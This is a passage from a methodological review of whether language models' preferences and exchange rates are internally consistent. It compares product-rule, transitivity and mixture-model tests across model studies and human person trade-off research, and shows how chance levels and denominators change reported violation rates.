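| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5 | 5.4 | 12.1 | 10.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.6 | 8.8 | 17.1 | 16.2 |

Every model's error was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. Some growth is inevitable because each extra answer adds noise. If all answers were equally noisy and there was no other error, going from 2 to 16 steps would multiply the average error by about 2.4. If a model overstated every difference by the same number of dollars, the error would grow 15-fold. The average error across the six models grew 3.7-fold, from 4.8 to 17.4 per cent, which is more than equal noise would produce but much less than a fixed overstatement would. For most models, the error curve flattens after 8 steps.

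Four paths are too few to establish a general pattern. Llama's confidence intervals imply that its answers added up almost exactly on two of the four paths even with 8 steps, so its average error comes from the other two. The paper also reports only the size of the errors, not their direction. The direction would show whether models exaggerate small steps, which would parallel the human pattern described below.

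### Limits of the dollar results

The models in this experiment judged what somebody else would pay, so their answers don't show what the models themselves prefer. Ford and colleagues also had no data from real users to check which of two conflicting answers was closer to the truth. The models stated amounts directly, whereas the exchange rates between lives come from repeated choices between two outcomes. A model might be more consistent in one format than in the other, and the study did not compare the two.

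The tests assume that a dollar counts the same in every comparison. That isn't true for a user who won't pay more than 300 dollars a night, because a room at 700 dollars and the same room at 1,000 dollars are equally out of reach. A model that accounts for such a limit could fail the tests while describing the user correctly. This is most likely to matter for the hotels, where two of the three listed prices were 550 dollars or more and one user's priority was a low price.

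Expressing the errors as a share of the price can also make them look small. In the previous section's flight example, the path predicted a difference of 65 dollars and the direct answer was 30. The 35-dollar gap is 10 per cent of the price of a flight that costs around 350 dollars, but more than half of the predicted difference. An exchange rate is a ratio of values, so the percentage of price understates how much an error in the difference affects it.

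The ranking of the models is less reliable than the overall finding, partly because Qwen answered with reasoning switched off, while Claude Opus 4.8 could vary how much it reasoned. Each type of question also had only one wording, chosen because it produced readable numbers in pilot runs. Other wordings could produce larger or smaller errors.

### The same test in people

Health economists have tested whether people's answers follow the product rule by asking them to make person trade-offs between groups of patients. These questions are closer than hotel prices to exchange rates between lives.

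Schwarzinger and colleagues gave 44 master's students descriptions of four chronic health states and one fatal condition, and asked them for a trade-off between every pair. They analysed the 39 students who were willing to trade and whose individual valuations matched their ranking of the states. None of the 39 met even a minimum standard of multiplicative consistency. Consistency was no better for pairs of similar severity or for pairs that left out the fatal condition.

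Twenty-two of the students also answered a version in which the reference group had 100 patients instead of 10. Their answers were no more consistent when chained. Rounding to whole patients matters less with larger numbers, so it was probably not the main cause of the errors.

Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, measured how large the errors are. Twenty people, mostly students, compared three conditions: blindness in one eye, blindness in both eyes, and blindness combined with deafness. In the person trade-off, they matched a group with the milder condition to 10 people with the worse one. In magnitude estimation, they said how many times as bad one condition was as another.

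| | Person trade-off | Magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of blindness equal to one case of blindness with deafness | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Cases of one-eye blindness equal to one case of blindness | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Predicted cases of one-eye blindness equal to one case of blindness with deafness | 8.5 | 42 |
| Direct answer | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| Chain error | 2.0 | 4.4 |

These rates come from group averages, so the chain errors are approximate, but their direction is clearer. When Baron and colleagues calculated the errors person by person, the predicted rate was on average higher than the rate from directly comparing the mildest condition with the worst, in every version of both tasks. They report that an earlier study by Ubel and colleagues found the same pattern.

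Averages can also hide inconsistency. *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, by Dolan and Tsuchiya, reports a study that asked members of the public to prioritise patients of different ages. Very few individual answers satisfied the product rule, but the rule held on average after the study excluded people whose answers didn't even fit a consistent order. If one person's prediction is twice the direct rate and another's is half of it, the errors cancel on a logarithmic scale and the group looks consistent. In a second experiment by Baron and colleagues, ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 showed no significant chain error on average, although only 15 per cent of participants were perfectly consistent.

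People's separate valuations also conflict with their direct choices. Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (1996), in *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices*, measured how economics students valued three health states. They then asked each student to choose between treating different numbers of patients, with the numbers set so that the student's valuations implied indifference. The students' choices did not match their valuations.

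One of the conditions, a harmless cyst on the hand, was rated 8 on a scale from 0 (normal health) to 100 (death). Taken literally, this means curing 13 people of the cyst would do more good than preventing one death. A rating that seems reasonable by itself can imply an absurd exchange rate.

### Why people's rates fail to chain

Fairness is one possible explanation. Some respondents want to give all patients an equal chance of treatment, and others want to treat the worst-off first. Either principle could lead them to give similar answers whatever the conditions are. Someone who always matches 10 patients with the worse condition to 30 with the milder one has a rate of 3 for every pair. The product rule predicts 9 across two steps, so the chain error is 3. This respondent may have a clear moral view that doesn't assign a fixed value to each condition.

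Baron and colleagues doubt that fairness is the main cause, because magnitude estimation involves no allocation of treatment and produced errors at least as large. Asking the two types of question together, so that participants would think of the trade-off as a ratio, did not reduce the errors. They suggest instead that people start from one condition and adjust too little for the difference when they judge another.

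Part of the error in the person trade-off may arise because the rate changes with the number of people. The standard group always had 10 patients, so the prediction applied a rate measured at 10 cases of blindness to a group of 26. As the previous section showed, a consistent chooser can fail such a test if the rate changes in this way. But this can't explain the error in magnitude estimation, which involves no numbers of people.

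Doctor and colleagues point out that earlier tests of the person trade-off checked several assumptions at once, so it is unclear why the tests failed. One of these assumptions, additivity, requires that moving one patient from fair to good health and another from poor to fair be worth the same as moving a single patient from poor to good. Someone who would rather help two patients than one understandably violates this assumption.

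People can make their answers more consistent when an interviewer points out a conflict. In the second experiment by Baron and colleagues, the interviewer showed participants their predicted and direct rates and asked whether they could reconcile the two while still giving their true opinion. Nearly all were willing to try. The average size of the error in the person trade-off fell from 1.06 to 0.46 on a logarithmic scale.

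It is less clear that the corrected answers were closer to what the participants really valued. The ratings and the person trade-offs agreed better after the checks, which the researchers take as a sign of greater validity. But in their analysis, the improvement came from lower ratings overall, not from the gain in chain consistency. *Preferences and person trade-offs* (2003) objects to forced corrections in general. It proves that a consistency rule imposed in some person trade-off studies holds only for a particular class of social values, so enforcing it may replace people's true preferences with false ones.

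### Moral exchange rates in models

No published study appears to have measured the three rates separately for moral goods, such as lives in different countries, and checked whether two of them predict the third in a language model. The published rates between lives come from fitted scales, which satisfy the product rule regardless of the model's choices.

The closest multiplicative tests come from the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method in which someone judges how many times as important one criterion is as another. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) has models make these judgments for criteria used to evaluate text. It accepts a table of ratios if Saaty's consistency ratio is at most 0.15. For three criteria, that limit allows a chain error of up to about 3.4.

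If a table exceeds the limit, the software changes the ratios to bring them closer to the product rule and calculates the final weights from the repaired table, so the weights can't show how consistent the model's original judgements were. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter limit of 0.1 and notes that many studies of this kind don't check consistency systematically.

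Studies of moral choices have tested whether models rank priorities consistently, which is a weaker requirement. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of dilemmas in which moral principles conflicted. In 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set, the choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Violating the same principle ranked first or second in seriousness in 28 of those 36, but the order of the other principles varied. Some choices also changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

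Even the 36 consistent rankings don't show how many violations of one principle a model would accept to prevent one violation of another. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests a stricter condition on choice probabilities in dilemmas about who should survive a car accident, but it doesn't compare chained exchange rates either.

The answers used to fit the existing scales are unlikely to fill the gap. Mazeika and colleagues sampled about 7 per cent of the possible pairs in their main set of outcomes. With seven quantities of each good, every pair of goods would have 49 possible comparisons, and random sampling at that rate would cover three or four. Although their method helps by favouring close comparisons, finding a separate switch point for each pair of goods would still require many more questions.

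## Preference cycles when answers are noisy

If a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no value scale can reproduce its choices, so no set of exchange rates fits them all. Researchers have looked for such preference cycles in language models more often than they have tested chained rates. But models answer inconsistently, so a cycle can appear by chance.

### Why a single cycle proves little

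Suppose a chooser ranks A first, B second and C third, but only weakly. It chooses A over B with probability 0.6, B over C with probability 0.6, and A over C with probability 0.7. If a researcher asks each question once, the answers form a cycle 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 for one direction plus 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 for the other).

By comparison, a chooser that really has cyclic preferences might choose A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.6 each. Its single answers form a cycle 28 per cent of the time, while random answers do so 25 per cent of the time. With only one answer per pair, it is hard to tell these three choosers apart.

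Repeating each question makes it much easier to distinguish real cycles from noise. With twenty answers per pair, the majority choices form a cycle about 2.5 per cent of the time for the weakly consistent chooser and 43 per cent of the time for the cyclic one. But among 1,000 triples as close as the first example, about 25 would still show cycles caused by noise alone.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

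The usual solution is to state transitivity as a rule about choice probabilities. This is stochastic transitivity, and it comes in several strengths. Suppose a model chooses A over B with probability 0.7 and B over C with probability 0.8:

| Form | Requirement for A over C | Lowest value allowed here |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one half | 0.5 |
| Moderate | At least the smaller of the other two | 0.7 |
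| Strong | At least the larger of the other two | 0.8 |

The weak form only rules out cycles of majority choices. If it holds for every triple, the options can be ranked, possibly with ties. The strong form also requires that, when A ranks above B and B ranks above C, the model picks A over C at least as often as it picks A over B and at least as often as it picks B over C.

The Bradley–Terry model, a common random utility model, goes further and fixes the exact probability, because the odds multiply. Odds of 7:3 and 4:1 give 28:3, so A must beat C with probability 0.90. This resembles the product rule for exchange rates, but odds measure how reliably a chooser prefers one option, while an exchange rate measures how many units of one good are worth the same as one unit of another. A language model can therefore satisfy the odds rule for single units and still have exchange rates that violate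 the product rule.

Passing a test of the weak form is also limited evidence that it holds. Most tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small or noisy data set passes easily. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) presents a test that instead assumes the weak form fails, so a data set passes only if it is strong enough to reject that assumption.

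With three options and twenty answers per pair, Toyoda's formula requires A to beat C in at least 15 of the 20 answers at the 5 per cent level, however clear the other two choices are. If A beats C in only 55 per cent of answers, reaching the threshold takes about 420 answers per pair. With more than three options, every triple has to pass. Few studies of language models collect that much data on close choices, which are the ones that matter for a switch point.

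### A chooser with several rankings

Stochastic transitivity treats variation in answers as error around one ranking. A mixture model instead assumes that the chooser has several rankings, each free of cycles, and draws one at random for each answer.

Such a chooser can produce a cycle of majority choices. Suppose it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. A is above B in two of the three, B is above C in two, and C is above A in two. The chooser therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability two thirds each, even though every ranking it uses is transitive. This is known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox.

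A mixture still limits the possible probabilities. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For up to five options, this condition on every triple is all that the mixture model requires. Larger sets need further conditions.

Neither the mixture model nor the weak form implies the other, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* gives an example in each direction. If a chooser always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only half the time, the weak form holds and the mixture model fails. If it chooses A over B with probability 0.6, B over C with probability 0.6, and A over C with probability 0.4, the mixture model holds and the weak form fails.

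### Does every random utility model satisfy the strong form?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses strong stochastic transitivity to test whether one noisy value scale can explain a model's choices. The study states that all random utility models satisfy this condition, which is true if the noise has the same distribution for every option. The choice probability then depends only on the gap between the two options' values. If A is valued above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or the gap between B and C.

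It is not true if some options are noisier than others. Take a Thurstonian model in which A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0.9 and spreads of 0, 0.1 and 10:

| Choice | Gap divided by combined spread | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 1.00 |
| B over C | 0.1 / 10.0 = 0.01 | 0.50 |
| A over C | 1.1 / 10 = 0.11 | 0.54 |

The strong form fails because it requires A to beat C with a probability of almost 1.00, and the actual probability is 0.54. The choices still give a consistent ranking of A, B, C. The weak form holds, and so does the moderate form, since 0.54 is above 0.50.

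The moderate form in fact holds for every model of this kind. Let d(x, y) be the combined spread of two options, √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)). The combined spread of A and C is never larger than d(A, B) + d(B, C), so

(μ(A) − μ(C)) / d(A, C) ≥ ((μ(A) − μ(B)) + (μ(B) − μ(C))) / (d(A, B) + d(B, C))

The right-hand side lies between the ratio for A and B and the ratio for B and C, so the ratio for A and C is at least as large as the smaller of those two, as the moderate form requires. Because Mazeika and colleagues give every outcome its own spread, a violation of the moderate or weak form would count against their scale, but a violation of the strong form alone would not.

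With other kinds of noise, even the weak form can fail. Suppose A is worth 2, 4 or 9, B is worth 1, 6 or 8, and C is worth 3, 5 or 7, with equal probability for each option's three values. Each option is worth 5 on average, the noise is independent, and the higher value wins. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses the term random utility broadly enough to include whole populations of rankings, which also covers the Condorcet example. A violation of the strong form therefore rules out little beyond a single scale with equal noise for every option.

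### Tests for cycles in people

Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people make cyclic choices between gambles. One of his sets ran from a 7 in 24 chance of winning 5.00 dollars to an 11 in 24 chance of winning 4.00 dollars, and each step raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. Someone who ignores such a small difference in probability will choose the larger prize from every neighbouring pair. The difference in probability between the first and last gambles is too large to ignore, so the same person may choose the safer one, which completes a cycle.

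Later researchers disputed how strong this evidence was. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) notes that Tversky tested only the weak form. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argued that the mixture model also needed testing, because choices that fit a mixture of ordinary rankings give no reason to suppose that a person has cyclic preferences.

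In their own three experiments, Birnbaum and Bahra found very few people with systematic cycles. A rule that ignores small differences should produce related cycles in related sets of gambles, but only one of 136 participants showed this. Most participants also seemed to change their preferences during the experiment, which undermines tests based only on choice proportions. A mixture of consistent rankings can produce a majority cycle. Real cycles can also go undetected, because if someone follows one cycle half the time and the opposite cycle the other half, every choice proportion is one half, which passes both the weak test and the mixture test.

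### Early results for language models

In the best-known result for language models, Mazeika and colleagues found a cycle rate below 1 per cent for the largest models. The rate fell sharply as models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which they regard as evidence that preferences become more coherent as models grow.

Low cycle rates are easy to reach for two reasons. Larger models gave more decisive answers, which produce fewer accidental cycles, and the outcomes varied widely. A model that ranked 500 outcomes perfectly, but flipped a coin whenever two were within 40 places of each other, would produce cycles in only about 0.9 per cent of random triples. The real test may have been harder, since its sampling method favoured outcomes of similar value. Even so, a rate below 1 per cent is compatible with many inconsistent choices between outcomes of similar value.

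Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) looked at closer choices in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. They tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of five gambles each. Three of the sets came from Tversky's study. They presented the chances and prizes in six formats and asked about every pair ten times in each order, for a total of 60,000 answers.

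Song and colleagues tested the weak form and the mixture model separately for each combination of model, gamble set and format, for a total of 600 tests. Each test's Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a transitive model than one that allows any probabilities. They counted a value below 0.316 as a violation and a value above 3.16 as support. Only 11 tests showed a violation, ten of the mixture model and one of the weak form.

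All 11 violations came from versions trained as chat assistants, and seven of them came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Format also mattered, since six of the 11 violations occurred when the prompt gave the chance as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign.

The base models' good results may be only weak evidence that their preferences are transitive. For five gambles, about 5 per cent of all possible sets of probabilities fit the mixture model and 12 per cent satisfy the weak form. A model that ignores the gambles and answers at random picks each gamble in a pair with probability one half, which is in the middle of the region the mixture model allows. With twenty answers per pair, random answering would give a Bayes factor of roughly 10 in favour of the mixture model and about 1 for the weak form, which is no evidence either way. A model that always picks the first gamble would give much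 the same result once the researchers had combined both orders. The mixture model consistently came out best for the base models, as it would if they barely reacted to the gambles.

### Seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* avoided sampling noise by reading choice probabilities directly from the models' output. Five models chose which of two everyday acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. One comparison was between a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and an American ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The comparisons did not involve numbers of lives or amounts of money.

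The researchers grouped the acts into six blocks by severity. Each block had one act per principle, which made 21 pairs. They presented every block in two orders, which gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all. They then applied three tests to each set. The weak test required the 21 majority choices to fit one ranking. The decisive test required every choice to match that ranking with a probability of at least 0.9. The mixture test checked whether any combination of the 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce the probabilities.

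| Model | Sets that fit one ranking | Sets that fit it decisively | Sets that fit a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Thirty-six of the 60 sets fit a ranking, far more than random choices would produce, since only 0.24 per cent of the possible choice patterns for seven options do. But the other 24 sets each contained at least one cycle, which repeating the same questions would not have removed. The counts don't measure how serious these cycles were, and a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.51 is enough to create one.

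The most convincing cycle appeared in the second block and involved a staff member who interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general who says he would never buy an American product. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 both failed the weak test on these three acts, in both orders, and on no others in the block. Neither sampling noise nor the order of the options explains this pattern.

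Few sets fit a mixture, but a model can fail the mixture test even when it has one clear ranking, if it makes more mistakes on some pairs than on others. When choices are nearly certain, the mixture model leaves almost no room for uneven errors. Suppose a model follows one ranking and chooses A over B with probability 0.99, B over C with 0.99 and A over C with 0.95. A mixture requires the first two probabilities minus the third to be at most 1, but here the result is 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 = 1.03. One of Llama 4's sets fit a single ranking decisively but failed the mixture test.

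### What happened when the order changed

The researchers compared the results for the two option orders in each model and block. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the options changed the ranking or the list of violations. In eight cases, it changed whether the choices fitted any ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in three of its six blocks. DeepSeek's result stayed the same in one block, and the other three models' results changed in every block.

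Some models reversed almost all of their choices in a block when the order changed. In its first block, Grok ranked liberty and physical care as the most serious violations in one order and the least serious in the other. Its two published rankings for that block differ on 20 of the 21 choices. Llama 4 and Gemini each reversed 20 of 21 choices in the fifth block.

A choice flips in this way when the model gives the same answer, "1" or "2", in both orders, so the models in these three blocks did that for nearly every pair. All six sets still count among the 36 that fit a ranking, although the two rankings in each block are almost exact opposites. A set can evidently pass the weak test even when it gives no information about what the model values.

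Strong position bias is the obvious explanation for the near-perfect reversals, but it doesn't fully explain the results. If a model always favoured the first option and the researchers listed the principles in one fixed order, the ranking would follow that order in every block and for every model, but the actual rankings differ. The same reversals would also appear if the analysis had matched some answers from the reversed prompts to the wrong act. Somebody could check this using the raw output probabilities, which the researchers have released.

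The models also answered without reasoning first, and the study leaves open whether reasoning would have made their rankings more consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) provides some evidence that it might. In that study, models complied more often with four basic axioms of rational choice when they reasoned before answering. But transitivity is only one of the four, and the overall score doesn't show how much of the gain came from it.

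### How averaging can create a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers over prompts before they test for consistency. To see the effect, the moral-values study averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. After averaging, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, while Llama 4 had 11 triples that violated the weak form. The four that passed all ranked physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people did in an earlier study of human moral judgement.

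Gemini is the clearest case, because none of its 12 separate sets fitted a mixture but their average did. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking doesn't match the ranking from any of the model's separate sets. The study reports the same for GPT-5.2, but its detailed results show that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave in the fourth block, in both orders.

Averaging makes the mixture test easy to pass. If several sets of probabilities each fit a mixture, their average fits a larger mixture that combines them, so the average can't fail when every set passes. The average can pass even when some sets fail. Averaging also pulls probabilities towards one half, where the mixture model allows almost any combination of them.

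The weak form behaves less predictably, because averaging can also create a cycle from blocks that each fit a ranking. Suppose a model's probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one block, which fits the ranking A-B-C. In another block they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fits B-C-A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

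The agreement about care and loyalty also has a simpler explanation. The models may have been judging how bad each act was, without giving any general priority to care over loyalty. People rated the physical-care violation as more serious than the loyalty violation in every block. The traps for stray cats scored 3.6 out of 5 and the ambassador's joke 2.8.

Mazeika and colleagues follow the usual practice of averaging over both orders of the options before they look for cycles. If a model ranks the options one way when A comes first and the opposite way when B comes first, the average hides the conflict. Testing each order separately before averaging would reveal it.

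### Several rankings or uneven noise

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* proposes that language models hold several rankings at once. The researchers asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which pedestrian a runaway car should hit, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They also varied the wording of the prompt.

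The researchers measured how far each triple fell short of the strong form. If A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with 0.8 and A beats C with only 0.65, the shortfall is 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15. Sampling noise creates some shortfall even for a consistent chooser. For a baseline, the researchers fitted a curve in which the choice probability could only rise with the gap between two items' average win rates, and generated 1,000 artificial data sets from it.

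The real shortfall was larger than the baseline for every model and every task. This held when each wording and each order was analysed separately, so averaging over prompts didn't cause it. In one full cycle from the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

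However, most of the evidence concerns the strong form, and the baseline assumes equal noise for every item. The study includes Mazeika and colleagues' value scale among the models its test covers, but that scale has unequal noise and can violate the strong form without any cycle. The baseline also uses average win rates in place of the underlying values. According to the study's derivation, this works best when the values are close together, which they may not be for language models that give near-certain answers.

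The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. Each ranking k has its own scores θ and its own share α of answers that are pure coin flips:

P(i over j in ranking k) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)))

The coin flips allow for cases where a model responds that it can't decide and picks at random. The study summarises the result as an effective number of rankings, which accounts for how often the model uses each one. Two equally common rankings count as 2, and three rankings used 59, 26 and 15 per cent of the time count as about 2.6.

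The table below shows the results for the car dilemmas. The middle column gives the average shortfall beyond the baseline, in percentage points, for a typical combination of wording and order.

| Model | Excess shortfall from the strong form | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.9 |
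| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.4 |

The two columns don't rise together, although one would expect them to if several rankings caused the violations. GPT-OSS had the smallest excess and almost four rankings. Gemma 4 31B violated the strong form, but the fit found only one ranking. OLMo 3 7B had an excess of 7.7 points on half-lives, and the fit again found a single ranking. Something else must explain at least part of the shortfall, and uneven noise is a plausible candidate.

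### How well a mixture predicts new choices

A model with five rankings has many more parameters than a model with one, so it will fit the same data better even if it doesn't predict new answers better. The researchers therefore held back all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The five-ranking mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without coin flips. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas.

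The advantage was small or absent for jokes and city populations. The study attributes this to the models having nearly one ranking in those tasks, but its own estimates for populations give four of the seven models more than two effective rankings, with 4.9 for OLMo. There is little reason to believe a model has extra rankings when they don't improve predictions.

A model that produces several rankings does not necessarily have several sets of values. City populations are a matter of fact, yet DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. The researchers describe this as structured confusion about particular items. Similar confusion could affect moral choices, where there is no correct answer to check against.

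### The Moral Machine results

The car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare. Each dilemma in this study had one pedestrian on each side, and the two differed in characteristics such as age, sex, profession and whether they were crossing legally. Since the number of victims never changed, the choices can't give an exchange rate between groups, but they show whether a model has a single order of priority.

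The human votes split into three rankings. The most common, with 59 per cent of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. The second, with 26 per cent, did nearly the opposite and protected doctors, executives and people who obeyed the law. The third had the remaining 15 per cent. Many people cast these votes, so the split shows disagreement between them and is little evidence of whether any one of them was inconsistent.

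Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking of whom to save, with children and pregnant women high and executives and criminals low. It resembled the main human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but was unrelated to the third human ranking. Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller model from the same family, had two main rankings that matched neither of the two most common human ones. In one of them, pregnant women ranked high but children in strollers ranked low. The two models' overall rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

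Comparing models by their overall rankings could also be misleading. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B looked similar overall, although some of their separate rankings differed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B looked different overall but shared some separate rankings.

The researchers acknowledge that they have not independently confirmed that these rankings exist inside the models. Noise that affects several items together could produce similar data. Some of the fits, including that for Qwen 2.5 14B on the car dilemmas, also did not converge properly.

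Birnbaum and Bahra's solution for people, looking at patterns across a whole block of answers, doesn't help here because the models answered every comparison in a separate prompt. Even if a model drew a new ranking each time, no two answers would come from the same draw, so the pattern of answers contains no information beyond the choice probabilities. Asking for several comparisons in one prompt would be more informative, because a model that used one ranking for the whole prompt should give answers consistent with it. But a model might also adjust its later answers to agree with its earlier ones, and the results would look the same.

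## How violation rates are counted and reported

The violation rate for the answers collected for *Do large language models rank moral values?* depends on whether choice sets or triples are counted. Of the 60 choice sets, 24 (40 per cent) contained at least one preference cycle. Each set has seven options and therefore 35 triples, and 39 of the 2,100 triples (1.9 per cent) formed a cycle. The second figure is the one to compare with the rate of below 1 per cent that Mazeika and colleagues found for the largest models, because they also counted triples.

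### Denominators and chance levels

Researchers count monotonicity violations either by whole curves or by pairs of points. *Incoherent Values?* counts curves, and 40.5 per cent of them fell at least once. *OptimismBench* (2026) counts pairs, but its questions concern probabilities rather than choices between outcomes. Depending on the model, 27.8 to 33.3 per cent of its English pairs moved in the wrong direction.

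Violation rates for steps and for curves can't be compared directly, because a seven-point curve has six steps at which it can fail. If 30 per cent of steps fell independently, 88 per cent of curves would fail. Under the same assumption of independence, a 40.5 per cent failure rate for curves corresponds to only about 8 per cent of steps. Random answers without ties would reverse half of all pairs, so the 47 per cent that *OptimismBench* reports for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese, based on 72 pairs, is hard to distinguish from guessing.

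Random answers violate transitivity in 25 per cent of triples. The three pairwise choices among A, B and C have eight possible patterns, of which two are cycles and the other six each match one ranking. If the researcher counts only triples whose first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, the chance rate is 50 per cent, because only the choice between A and C remains and one of its two answers creates a cycle.

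Random choices are less likely to match a complete ranking when there are more options. Seven options have 21 pairs, which allow 2²¹ = 2,097,152 patterns of choices. Only 7! = 5,040 of these, about 0.24 per cent, match a ranking. With five options, 120 of 1,024 patterns do, or 11.7 per cent, so pass rates from sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

| What the researcher counts | What counts as a violation | Rate for random answers |
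|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring points on a curve, no ties | The second is lower | 50% |
| Seven-point curves, no ties | At least one fall | 99.98% |
| Series of seven single answers | Anything except no switch or one switch in the right direction | 93.75% |
| All triples | A cycle | 25% |
| Triples whose first two choices form a chain | A cycle | 50% |
| Sets of five options | No ranking fits | 88.3% |
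| Sets of seven options | No ranking fits | 99.76% |

Converting every result to the same unit is safer than dividing each published rate by its chance level, which can still give different figures for the same answers. For the moral choices, the violation rate is 40 per cent of the chance level when counted by set and 7 per cent when counted by triple.

Rates for chains can be converted to rates for all triples. In a cycle, any two of the three choices form a chain. In a triple that fits the ranking A-B-C, only the choices between A and B and between B and C do. If the order of the questions has nothing to do with the ranking, every cycle therefore counts but only a third of the other triples do. With c as the share of all triples that are cycles and v as the share of chains that end in one,

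v = 3c / (1 + 2c), or c = v / (3 − 2v)

Two studies need this conversion. Buchanan and Foster scored only chains, and 14.3 per cent of Claude 4.5 Haiku's ended in a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge which of two long answers to a question was better, and it classes triples without a chain as not testable. Assuming that its rates leave those triples out, the transitivity results compare as follows:

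| Model and type of choice | Published rate | Cycles per 100 triples |
|---|---|---|
| Largest models, mixed outcomes | Below 1% of triples | Below 1 |
| GPT-4o, long answers | 4.7% of chains | 1.6 |
| Five models, moral violations | 40% of sets | 1.9 |
| Llama 4, long answers | 12.2% of chains | 4.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, portfolios | 14.3% of chains | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5, long answers | 15.3% of chains | 5.7 |
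| Random answers | | 25 |

The range shrinks from a factor of more than 40 to about six, or somewhat more depending on how far below 1 per cent the largest models were. The remaining differences still can't be used to rank the models, because sets with closer options produce more cycles.

Some results can't go into the table because their denominator is unclear. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested film recommendations by four small open models and reports transitivity violations of 5 to 13 per cent, but the abstract doesn't give the denominator. If it is all triples, the worst model's violation rate is about half what random choices would produce. If it is chains (A chosen over B and B over C), the range is only 1.7 to 4.7 cycles per 100 triples.

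The same models violated another rule, contraction consistency, 37 to 65 per cent of the time. This rule requires that a film chosen from a long list is also chosen from any shorter list that contains it. Upadhyay concludes that the models handle pairs far more consistently than larger sets. But a model that picks at random from a shorter list of m films breaks this rule with probability 1 − 1/m, which is 50 per cent for two films and 80 per cent for five. Part of the gap between the two rules' violation rates could therefore come from differences in how often random choices break each rule.

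### How often and how large

A failure rate also depends on the number of answers per question. Suppose a model's direct answer about two flights differs on average by 5 dollars from the sum of its two answers through a third flight, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 dollars. With 15 answers per question, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 17.5 dollars either side of the measured gap, so a gap of 5 dollars passes. With about 185 answers per question, the same gap fails, even though the model is no less consistent and 5 dollars is a trivial amount for a flight. For this reason, Ford and colleagues report the size of each gap and the number of reversed preferences alongside the failure rate.

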